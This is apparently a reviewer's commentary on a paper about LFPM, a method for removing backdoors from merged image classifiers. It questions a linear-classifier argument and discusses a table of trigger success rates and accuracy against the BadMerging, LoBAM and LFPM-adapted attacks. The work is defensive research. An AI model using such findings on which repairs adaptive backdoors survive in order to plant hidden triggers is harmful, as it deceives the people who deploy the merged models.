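The theory behind the first step has a gap. For a linear classifier with weights $W$, a feature change $\Delta z$ leaves every class score unchanged when $W^\top\Delta z=0$. The paper uses this condition to describe the features that a trigger disturbs. But a trigger that changes the backdoored model's answer must change its scores, so the condition can't hold in that model and describes only how a repaired model should respond. The method can still work in practice because the training objective doesn't enforce the condition.

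The next table gives the trigger's success rate on the car photographs, then the mean clean accuracy over six tasks. In the last column, the attacker knows how LFPM works and has tried to make the backdoor resist it.

| Repair of the merged model | BadMerging | LoBAM | Attack adapted to LFPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 / 63.6 | 86.1 / 58.4 | 100.0 / 62.7 |
| Subtracting a planted backdoor (Pawlak and colleagues) | 64.2 / 42.9 | 8.6 / 38.8 | 80.1 / 44.0 |
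| SAU | 63.0 / 47.0 | 7.3 / 49.2 | 99.2 / 54.9 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 10.0 / 40.6 | 3.2 / 53.7 | 32.3 / 41.1 |
| PAM | 4.4 / 46.7 | 3.1 / 52.2 | 18.1 / 49.1 |
| LFPM | 0.5 / 58.7 | 3.8 / 54.5 | 2.4 / 57.1 |

Against BadMerging, LFPM had the lowest ASR and the highest accuracy of the five repairs. Its ASR was far below the untouched car model's 79.3%, so it must have reduced the model's general weakness to this trigger as well as the backdoor. PAM and sharpness-aware training left slightly lower ASRs than LFPM against LoBAM, but LFPM's accuracy was one to two points higher.

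PAM reduced accuracy by 17 points on the model merged with BadMerging, much more than on single networks such as a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where the loss was about two points. LFPM reduced accuracy by five points on average. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on EuroSAT and from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs, but by three points or less on the other four tasks. ImageNet contains mostly everyday photographs, so training on it may do little to preserve accuracy on satellite images and traffic signs.

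The LFPM tests also measured the attack success rate along the straight line from the backdoored merged model to the repaired one. LFPM had the lowest average rate under both BadMerging and LoBAM, and the rate also fell rapidly with PAM and sharpness-aware training. If distance from the backdoored weights is what stops retuning from restoring a backdoor, LFPM should be fairly durable. A direct test would be to retune the repaired merged model on a few triggered images and compare it with a benign merge.
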